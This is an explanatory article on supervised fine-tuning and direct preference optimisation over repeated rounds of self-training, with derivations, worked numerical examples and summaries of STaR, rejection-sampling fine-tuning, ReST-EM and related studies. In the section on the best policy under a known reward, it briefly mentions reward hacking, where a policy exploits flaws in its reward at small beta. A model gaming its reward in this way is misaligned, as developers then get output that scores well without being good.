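# Direct preference optimisation and supervised fine-tuning over repeated rounds of self-training

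## Background on language models, preference data and self-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjust a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. SFT raises the probability of given target answers. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same question and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The answers can come from people, another model, or the model being trained. In the last case, a developer can repeat the process over several rounds. In each round, the updated model writes new answers, a person or an automated system selects the good ones, and training continues on those. This is called self-training or self-improvement.

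### The probability of a response

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce a response, a computer draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

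$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of T tokens (y₁, y₂ and so on), and θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a distribution over possible actions, and researchers also use the word for a language model seen in this way.

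Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, work through an example with a much cruder model that looks back only one word. The probability of the sentence "I want English food" is the product of five factors, 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68, the last being the probability that the sentence ends after "food". The product is 0.000031. This ordinary sentence gets such a low probability mainly because "English" has a probability of only 0.0011 after "want".

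A response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.2, has a probability of roughly 10 to the power of −350, which a computer's standard number format would round to zero. Logarithms solve this problem because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. The 500-token response has a log-probability of about −805 and the restaurant sentence one of about −10.4, both easy to store. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more probable text. Sums are also more convenient for training, since each token contributes a separate term.

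For a given prompt, the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one. Training that makes some responses more likely must therefore make others less likely, including responses that appear nowhere in the training data. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality. A response's raw log-probability is therefore a poor guide to how good it is. The change in the same response's log-probability during training is much more informative.

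### Post-training, preference pairs and reward

Initial training, or pretraining, teaches a model to continue text, which is not the same as answering a request. In *Post-training*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. Post-training is the training that follows pretraining and addresses such failures. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting which data went into a model, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the main components of current post-training recipes, with DPO typically after SFT.

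SFT needs examples of good responses. Preference training needs only comparisons, and a person can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write either. Each preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In one of the pairs that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the prompt asks whether garlic helps with colds. The chosen response is that it can help but may make you stink, and the rejected response is that garlic is possibly one of the best natural antibiotics. The label records only which response was preferred, not why or by how much. An annotator who ranks four responses instead of two produces six pairs, one for each possible combination.

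To turn these verdicts into something a computer can optimise, researchers usually assume that every response has a numerical score, its reward, and that a higher score makes a win more likely without guaranteeing it. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

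The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%. This rises to about 88% for a difference of 2 and about 98% for a difference of 4. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 3 and 2 give the same probabilities as rewards of 103 and 102.

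The formula assumes more consistency than real judges may have. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 88% of the time. No set of scores can represent a group of people who on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

Developers can fit the scores with a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer they replace so that it outputs a single number. They train it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. The trained model is a noisy stand-in for human judgement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, keeps the formula but replaces the separate reward model with a reward expressed through the policy's own probabilities.

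### The reference model and KL divergence

A policy that chases reward and nothing else will move towards whatever scores well. Jurafsky and Martin warn that it will typically forget what it learned in pretraining, since the preference data are tiny by comparison. The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and to charge the policy for moving away from it. Training then maximises

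$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where the first term is the average reward of the policy's responses and β (beta) sets the price of distance. A larger beta means a smaller change. The distance itself is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

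Suppose that only two responses are possible and that the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. If the policy gives them 80% and 20%, its KL divergence from the reference is 0.19; at 99% and 1%, it is 0.64. A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log-ratio.

KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two distributions in the 80/20 case changes the value from 0.19 to 0.22. The direction used in the formula above heavily penalises a policy for producing responses to which the reference model assigned nearly zero probability. The penalty is fairly small when a policy stops producing responses it used to give. In the two-response example, dropping one response altogether gives a divergence of only 0.69.

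### On-policy and off-policy data

Training data also differ in where they come from. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call learning off-policy when the responses do not come from the current policy, such as human demonstrations, a stronger model's outputs, or old samples from an earlier version of the same model. On-policy learning uses responses sampled from the current policy and feedback on them. Off-policy data can contain behaviour that the model would rarely produce by itself, while on-policy data contain the mistakes it actually makes.

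The RLHF Book's *Definitions* appendix distinguishes two uses of "on-policy". In reinforcement learning proper, data are on-policy only if the current weights generated them, so a single update makes them stale. In preference training, the term is used more loosely for data from the same version of the model, such as the checkpoint from which preference training starts. Self-training in rounds is on-policy only in the looser sense. The model generates a large batch of responses and trains on it for many steps, so by the last step the weights differ slightly from those that generated the data. Sampling again at the start of the next round provides data from the current weights.

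### One round of self-training

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improvement as a closed loop of acquiring data, selecting from it and training. Each round has four steps.

1. Sample. The current model writes several responses to each prompt. Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more per prompt, with enough randomness in the drawing of tokens that the responses differ.
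2. Judge. A person or a program scores each response or marks it right or wrong.
3. Build the training set. For SFT, the developer keeps the good responses and throws the rest away. For DPO, the developer matches good responses with bad ones.
4. Train. The updated model then does the sampling in the next round.

If a model samples eight solutions to a mathematics problem and three are correct, SFT gets three target responses, while DPO can get up to fifteen pairs, each matching a correct solution with an incorrect one. If all eight are correct, SFT gets eight targets and DPO gets nothing, because there is no incorrect solution to pair them with. If all eight are incorrect, neither method gets anything. The two methods can therefore train on slightly different sets of problems even when the samples and correctness labels are the same.

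Scoring responses on a scale allows more ways to select training examples. Lambert gives a toy example of five prompts with four scored responses each. Keeping the best response to each prompt yields five training examples. Keeping the five best responses overall also yields five, but two come from one prompt and none from another, and this rule can favour easy prompts. The rule is also less reliable if the scores come from a Bradley-Terry reward model, because that model learned from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which do not determine how scores for different prompts compare.

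The judge in step 2 can be an answer key, which is a list of known final answers for mathematics or a set of tests that the code must pass for programming. An answer key takes little compute to apply and stays the same from one round to the next, but it exists only for tasks with checkable results, and it also passes solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The judge can also be a reward model, which can score open-ended writing, where no key exists. Its scores are most trustworthy for responses similar to those in its training data, and the policy may move away from such responses over repeated rounds.

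Human judgements are the closest to what preference training is meant to capture, but collecting them is slow and expensive. Yang and colleagues don't count a loop as self-improvement if people must label every round, because their definition requires the loop to run automatically once it has started. They do allow outside verifiers, teacher models and reward models. The training step is the same whoever supplied the labels, though, so experiments with human or simulated human judges bear on the same questions.

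The model can also judge its own responses. A developer may prompt it to grade them or check them against written principles, or may take the most common final answer among many samples as correct. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that covers several of these filters, warns that biases may grow when one model is both author and judge. Majority voting, for example, labels a wrong answer as correct when the model usually makes the same mistake.

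### Pass@1 and pass@N

On tasks with checkable answers, the usual measure of success is the share of problems a model solves. Pass@1 is the share solved with one attempt per problem, and pass@N is the share solved at least once in N attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and pass@N is the average of this chance over all problems (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*).

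The two measures can move in opposite directions. Imagine a test with only two problems:

| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| After training | 100% | 10% | 55% | 82.6% |

Training slightly helps a user who wants one answer but hurts a user who can draw ten answers and check them. It also hurts the next round of self-training, which can learn only from the correct responses among its samples. With a success rate of 10%, for example, eight samples contain no correct solution 43% of the time.

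Measuring pass@N takes some care. It is tempting to estimate p from a handful of samples and put it into the formula, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show that this gives a biased estimate. They draw a larger number n of samples per problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the share of all possible groups of N samples that contain at least one success:

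$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - \binom{n-c}{N} \Big/ \binom{n}{N}$$

### Same samples, different training

SFT and DPO can share the first two steps of a self-training round, in which the model writes responses and a judge rates them. The methods diverge when the developer builds the training set. Both shift probability towards the responses that the judge rated higher, but SFT makes no use of the bad responses, while DPO learns from the contrast between good and bad ones. Each round builds on the results of the last, so a small difference after one round may grow over five. The choice of method, the order in which a developer uses the two, and how often each is used may therefore affect the final model.

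## Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own selected answers

The training set for SFT is a list of prompts, each with a target response. The loss is the negative log-probability of the targets, averaged over the training set D:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right]$$

A target token adds 1.6 to the loss if the model gives it probability 0.2, but only 0.1 if the model gives it probability 0.9. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that, as Lambert explains, the model learns to write responses rather than prompts.

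### The gradient

Training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the direction that raises the log-probability of the targets. The effect is easiest to follow at a single position in the text. The model first computes a score, or logit, for every token v in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to one logit is

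$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = \pi_\theta(v) - \mathbb{1}[v = y_t]$$

where the last term is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. Suppose that the target has probability 0.2 and two alternatives have 0.5 and 0.3. The gradient pushes the target's logit up with strength 0.8 and the alternatives down with strengths 0.5 and 0.3. The downward push depends only on how probable an alternative is. A token that would have led to an equally good answer loses as much as a mistake with the same probability.

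SFT does not explicitly penalise rejected answers. Once a filter has removed a wrong answer from the training set, the loss is the same as if the model had never produced it. Reinforcement learning can give the wrong answer a negative weight and lower its probability directly. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) calls this "a mechanism absent in SFT". *SRFT* (2025), a paper on combining SFT with reinforcement learning, uses rewards of 1 and −1 and splits the reinforcement learning objective into two parts. The part for correct responses has the same form as SFT, and the other part handles incorrect responses.

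It is unclear how much SFT loses by not penalising wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on science questions with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt, then reinforces those that score above the group's average and suppresses those below it. They also ran a version that learned only from correct responses, which amounts to SFT on constantly refreshed samples. The two were similar in how well they learned the new task and retained old abilities. However, in *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found that GRPO beat one round of filtered SFT by 8 to 11 percentage points on synthetic counting problems, with the same prompts and the same answer checker. But GRPO drew new samples 300 times during training and the SFT runs drew theirs once, so the gap can't be attributed solely to GRPO's use of wrong answers.

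### A filtered round, step by step

Each round begins with the model generating N answers to each prompt. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, for example, sample 50 at a temperature of 0.75. The temperature is the number the logits are divided by before the softmax. Values below 1 favour tokens that are already likely. At a temperature of 0.7, two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 are drawn with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 instead.

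The filter then keeps either every correct response or, if it uses a reward model, usually only the highest-scoring of the N responses to each prompt (best-of-N selection). Best-of-N selection can help more when the samples differ widely in quality. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, measures the potential gain by the gap between the maximum and median reward among the samples.

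Most responses that pass a correctness filter come from easy problems. Chaudhry sampled 192 responses to each of 100 problems, about a third of which were hard for the model. After Chaudhry filtered the responses and removed exact duplicates, 7,961 remained, and only 595 of those were for hard problems. Developers can limit this imbalance by capping the number of responses kept per problem.

Finally, the developer trains on the selected responses with the ordinary SFT loss. If correct responses receive a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, the first training step follows the same gradient as basic reinforcement learning on that reward, apart from the effects of any capping or removal of duplicates. Later steps differ because the weights change while the samples stay the same.

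### STaR, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and ReST-EM

Three early methods filled in these steps differently.

| | STaR | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | ReST-EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per problem | 1 | 100 | 32 for mathematics, 64 for code |
| Filter | Correct final answer | Correct answer and calculations, one response per distinct list of equations | Correct answer or passed tests, at most 10 responses per problem |
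| Failed problems | Second attempt with the answer as a hint | Only the human solution | Left out of that round |
| Rounds | Until accuracy levels off | One | Several |

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning before each answer, always choosing the most probable next token, and kept the reasoning for training if the answer was right. Repeating this process stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because failed problems provide no training signal. They therefore showed the model the correct answer to each failed problem, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and deleted the hint from the training example, as if the model had solved the problem unaided. On a test of common-sense questions, the model solved 78.2% of the training problems without hints and another 8.5% with them.

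Faulty reasoning can easily pass the filter on this test because each question has five options, so a guess is right a fifth of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at higher temperatures instead of using hints, they got worse models because more of the correct answers came from bad reasoning.

Later work nevertheless settled on sampling many responses. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, introduced rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) in the form shown in the table. They trained a model on human solutions to school mathematics problems, sampled new solutions from it, and filtered them. They then trained the original pretrained model on the human solutions and the filtered samples together. A model with 7 billion parameters produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions per problem, but only 5.25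 distinct lists of equations. A 33-billion-parameter model produced 88.7 correct solutions per problem but only 2.78 distinct lists, and RFT did not improve it. Keeping the duplicates made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that the variety of solutions matters more than their number.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) presents ReST-EM, which trains on no human-written solutions. It also omits STaR's hints, which in preliminary experiments had produced many correct answers with incorrect reasoning. Like STaR, it starts training from the original model in every round.

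These methods are no longer used as complete recipes, but later practice has kept their core of sampling, filtering and SFT, often as a stage before reinforcement learning. Meta used rejection sampling alone for the earlier versions of its *Llama 2* chat model, then added reinforcement learning on top. *Aryabhata* (2025), which describes a model for an Indian entrance exam in mathematics, used four samples per question and kept the correct ones for SFT. It used the 31,470 questions without a correct sample only for reinforcement learning, whereas STaR would have used hints. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026), Deng, Tong and colleagues used some of the discarded errors to build training texts in which a wrong attempt is followed by a prompt to reflect and a correct solution. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the literature poorly documents how developers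 choose prompts and reward models for rejection sampling.

### An ideal round without a filter

Suppose that a developer samples from the model at a temperature of 1, keeps everything and trains on it. With unlimited samples, the SFT loss for a prompt becomes

$$-\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = H(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

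where H, the entropy of the old model's distribution, does not depend on the new weights. The KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the new model equals the old one. The model is its own target, and an ideal round changes nothing.

Finite samples add noise. If a model gives each of two answers 50% of the time, ten samples will split evenly only about a quarter of the time. If they split 6–4, fine-tuning that fits them exactly moves the model to 60% and 40%. The next round starts from there, and nothing in the training corrects the shift. The typical error from sampling is 16 percentage points with ten samples and 1.6 with a thousand.

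This drift can harm the model. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a round of SFT on its own unfiltered samples made Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, worse at following instructions at any practical learning rate. The post suggests this may happen because every finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so each training step moves the weights a little.

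Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, where six models wrote better code after SFT on their own unfiltered outputs. But they sampled those outputs with particular settings for temperature and for truncation, which excludes unlikely tokens, so the models were trained towards an altered distribution instead of their own.

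### An ideal round with a perfect filter

Now suppose that the filter keeps every correct answer and no wrong one. With r(x, y) equal to 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the target distribution is

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y' \mid x)\, r(x,y')}$$

This is the old distribution restricted to correct answers and scaled up to sum to one. For a prompt with two correct answers, A and B, the numbers might be:

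| | Answer A (correct) | Answer B (correct) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| After one ideal round | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After two ideal rounds | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

The filter passes 40% of the samples, so each correct answer's probability is divided by 0.4, and A remains three times as likely as B. In the second round every sample passes, so the model is again trained to match its own distribution, and any further change is drift.

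Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among all distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the old model. In the example, its divergence is 0.92, compared with 1.06 for an even split between A and B and 1.20 for putting all the probability on A.

SFT never penalises the wrong answers, but a perfect fit still leaves them with no probability. The missing penalty matters when training stops early. If a round moves the probabilities only halfway to the target, they become 0.525, 0.175 and 0.3. A second round then has the same target and can remove more of the wrong answers.

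### Why real rounds differ

Actual training sets contain few samples per prompt, so *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) distinguishes the idealised update from the practical one, in which the number of accepted samples is random. A problem that the model rarely solves can contribute no examples to a round. Even with 192 samples per problem, 5 of Chaudhry's 100 problems had no correct response.

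The success rate on such a problem can still rise, because all prompts share the same weights. When Zelikman and colleagues taught a model addition without hints, it generally did poorly on sums of one length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. Training on short sums eventually led the model to answer longer ones correctly, and those answers then passed the filter. A second round can therefore include problems that the first missed. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, two or three rounds did slightly better than one round with three times the samples. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) also reports gains that build up over rounds of code generation, with a strict filter that runs the code.

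Improvement that spreads from prompt to prompt may not reflect greater skill at the task. In Chaudhry's experiment, one round of RFT barely changed accuracy when the model always chose the most probable token, but accuracy on randomly sampled responses rose from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. The model got better at finishing its responses and stating the answer on the required line. A control run with GRPO that rewarded only the format reached 60.3%, so formatting alone could explain the gain.

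In practice, a round of self-training also changes the proportions among correct answers. Sampling at a temperature below 1 favours answers that were already common. Removing duplicates has the opposite effect. If A and B both appear among the samples and the developer keeps one copy of each, the target is 0.5 for each instead of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

Best-of-N selection changes the proportions far more. If a reward model scores B slightly above A, and both above the wrong answers, B is selected whenever it is among the samples. With four samples, the target is 0.53 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.13 for the wrong answers. With 16, B's share rises to 0.81, although it started at 0.1 and B is only slightly better than A. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of SFT with scores computed from the model's own probabilities, and shows that it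 converges on the top-scoring response as the numbers of prompts and samples grow. Repeating the round has a similar effect to drawing more samples. Two ideal rounds with four samples each also bring B to 0.81.

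## How direct preference optimisation learns from pairs

DPO also learns from the wrong answers that filtered SFT discards. Its loss comes from the same KL-penalised objective that developers use with a separate reward model, although the loss itself doesn't resemble reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* solves that objective algebraically, which makes the separate reward model unnecessary.

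### The best policy for a known reward

Suppose that every response has a known reward. For one prompt, the policy should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r equals β log e^(r/β). The objective then becomes

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

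Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses. It makes the probabilities in π* add up to one and does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r(x,y)/β) and divided by Z(x).

Take the earlier prompt with two correct answers, A and B, and give correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0:

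| | Answer A (correct) | Answer B (correct) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Best policy, beta = 1 | 0.483 | 0.161 | 0.356 |
| Best policy, beta = 0.5 | 0.623 | 0.208 | 0.169 |
| Best policy, beta = 0.1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.00007 |

A stays three times as likely as B throughout, since both have the same reward. As beta shrinks towards zero, the best policy's probabilities approach 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which are also the target of an ideal round of SFT with a perfect filter. With a correctness reward, the two methods therefore have nearly the same target when beta is small. With a graded reward, their targets differ because a small beta concentrates the policy on the top-scoring responses. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook that derives DPO for image generators, warns of lower diversity, unstable training and reward hacking (exploiting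 flaws in the reward) with a small beta.

The formula gives a target but no practical way to reach it, because Z(x) is a sum over far more responses than any computer could go through.

### From the policy back to the reward

DPO gets around this by running the formula backwards. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is best for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

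Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one (the "winner" and the "loser"), the probability that a judge prefers y_w is

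$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The last step replaces the unknown π* with the model in training and fits it to the judge's choices, just as developers fit an ordinary reward model. The resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

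Each of the two terms inside the sigmoid is an implicit reward, equal to beta times the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the reference model. The margin is the difference between the two rewards. The loss requires no sampling during training. It uses four log-probabilities per pair, and the two from the frozen reference model can be computed in advance.

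The cancellation also explains why DPO needs pairs. With a single scored response, Z(x) would remain in the equation, and *GIFT* (2025) points out that standard DPO therefore can't learn from such data. Losing the Z(x) term is otherwise harmless, because adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

The derivation shows that reinforcement learning and DPO share an optimum if judges behave as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the pairs cover the relevant responses, and the model can represent the best policy. It does not show that training on a limited set of pairs reaches that optimum. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that DPO was meant to replace, can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks if developers tune PPO carefully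 and use on-policy samples.

### The gradient

The derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\left(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\right)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)\right]$$

where r̂ is the implicit reward. Training moves against the gradient, so the term with y_w pushes the chosen response's log-probability up. Taken alone, it is exactly the SFT update for that response. The term with y_l pushes the rejected response's log-probability down, as if SFT were running in reverse.

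The sigmoid in front is the pair's weight, which equals the probability, according to the implicit reward, that the judge would have preferred the rejected response. The weight is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, in which case the pair has almost no further effect. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a version without the weight produced degenerate text. This is unsurprising, because without the weight, training can keep lowering a rejected response's log-probability, which has no lower limit.

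### A worked example

Suppose that beta is 0.1, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and that the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −115. Training starts from the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero, and so is the margin between them. The loss is therefore −log 0.5 = 0.693, and the weight is 0.5. Every pair starts with this margin, loss and weight, however good or bad its responses are.

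After some training, the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 1, to −119, and that of the rejected response has fallen by 2, to −117. The chosen response is now 2.7 times as probable as before, and the rejected response is about a seventh as probable. Their implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.2. The table compares this outcome with others.

| | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Margin | Loss | Weight |
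|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Both move as intended | +1 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.43 |
| Both move the wrong way | −2 | +1 | −0.3 | 0.854 | 0.57 |
| Both fall | −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.43 |
| Much later | +5 | −17 | 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.10 |

The second and fourth rows have the same loss because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. A run can therefore reach the same loss while the chosen response becomes less probable, and this often happens in practice.

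A falling loss also doesn't mean that the model now favours the chosen response. With log-probabilities of −119 for the chosen response and −117 for the rejected one, the rejected response is still about seven times as likely, down from 148 times. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, emphasise that DPO rewards a gain over the reference model, which a policy can make while still giving the worse response a higher probability. The optimal policy under the original objective also gives the worse response a higher probability if the reference model favours it strongly enough. However, the comparison with the reference model stops DPO from treating a response as bad at the outset merely because it is long.

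At a beta of 0.1, the weight falls slowly. The odds between the two responses must change by a factor of 3.6 billion to bring it down to 0.10, as in the last row. With a beta of 0.5, the change of +1 and −2 would give a margin of 1.5, a loss of 0.20 and a weight of 0.18. A larger beta therefore allows a smaller change in the policy to reach the same loss.

If judges disagree, training can settle at a finite margin. If a model gives two answers 50% of the time each and judges prefer the first 73% of the time, the conflicting labels balance when the margin is 1. At a beta of 1, this means probabilities of 73% and 27%. At a beta of 0.1, it means a change of 10 in the log of the odds, which gives the first answer a probability of 99.995%. If a developer instead draws two answers at a time and runs ideal SFT on the winners, the first answer reaches only 62%. Fully trained DPO at a typical beta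 can thus turn a moderate preference into near-certainty in one round, although real runs usually stop well before that. When the labels come from an answer key, they never conflict, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and the penalty on distance no longer limits the change.

### DPO beside SFT

| | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A prompt and a target response | A prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response |
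| Wrong answers | They lose probability only as the targets gain it | The loss pushes them down directly |
| Anchor | Nothing in the loss; only the starting weights, the learning rate and the number of steps limit the change | A frozen reference model |
| The push fades when | The target is already probable | The margin over the reference model is large |

DPO ties the policy to the reference model less tightly than the KL penalty in the objective it is derived from. The KL divergence covers every response the policy might generate, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios relative to the reference model. The loss has no term for responses outside the data.

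For any one prompt with freshly drawn samples, the first step of DPO in a round moves the weights, on average, in the same direction as the first step of SFT on the correct answers, even though only DPO trains on the wrong ones. This is because an ideal round of unfiltered SFT changes nothing, so its pushes on correct and wrong answers must cancel. Pushing the wrong answers down therefore moves the weights in the same direction as pushing the correct ones up.

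SFT and DPO also differ in the size of their steps. For a prompt with one correct and one wrong answer, the SFT push on the log-odds between them is 1 − p, where p is the model's success rate, so it shrinks from 0.5 at a success rate of 50% to 0.1 at 90%. The DPO push at the start of a round is beta times 0.5, or 0.05 when beta is 0.1, whatever the success rate. DPO therefore puts more relative emphasis than SFT on prompts that the model already mostly gets right, provided that the samples include at least one wrong answer to pair. After the first step, the directions of the updates also start to differ, because the samples no longer match the policy. The SFT push becomes very small once the correct answers hold nearly all the probability, while DPO keeps pushing the probability of a wrong answer down from 1% to 0.01% and below.

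Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, study a case in which the rejected responses matter even less. The chosen responses are fixed, for instance because people or a stronger model wrote them, and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the current policy at every step. The push on those samples then averages out almost completely. For a small beta, Pan and colleagues prove that the gradient is approximately that of

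$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right)$$

so DPO becomes SFT with a mild penalty for leaving the reference model. They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with two sets of prompts and five benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model, the starting model scored 12.7%. SFT on the chosen responses to one set of prompts raised this to 35.8%, and this form of DPO to 37.6%. Most of the other differences were under one point, though DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, so the rejected samples may have helped slightly.

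In self-training, unlike in this setting, a developer picks the rejected responses because they are bad. They are therefore not a random sample of what the model writes, and their effects on the model during training don't average out. The model also writes the chosen responses.

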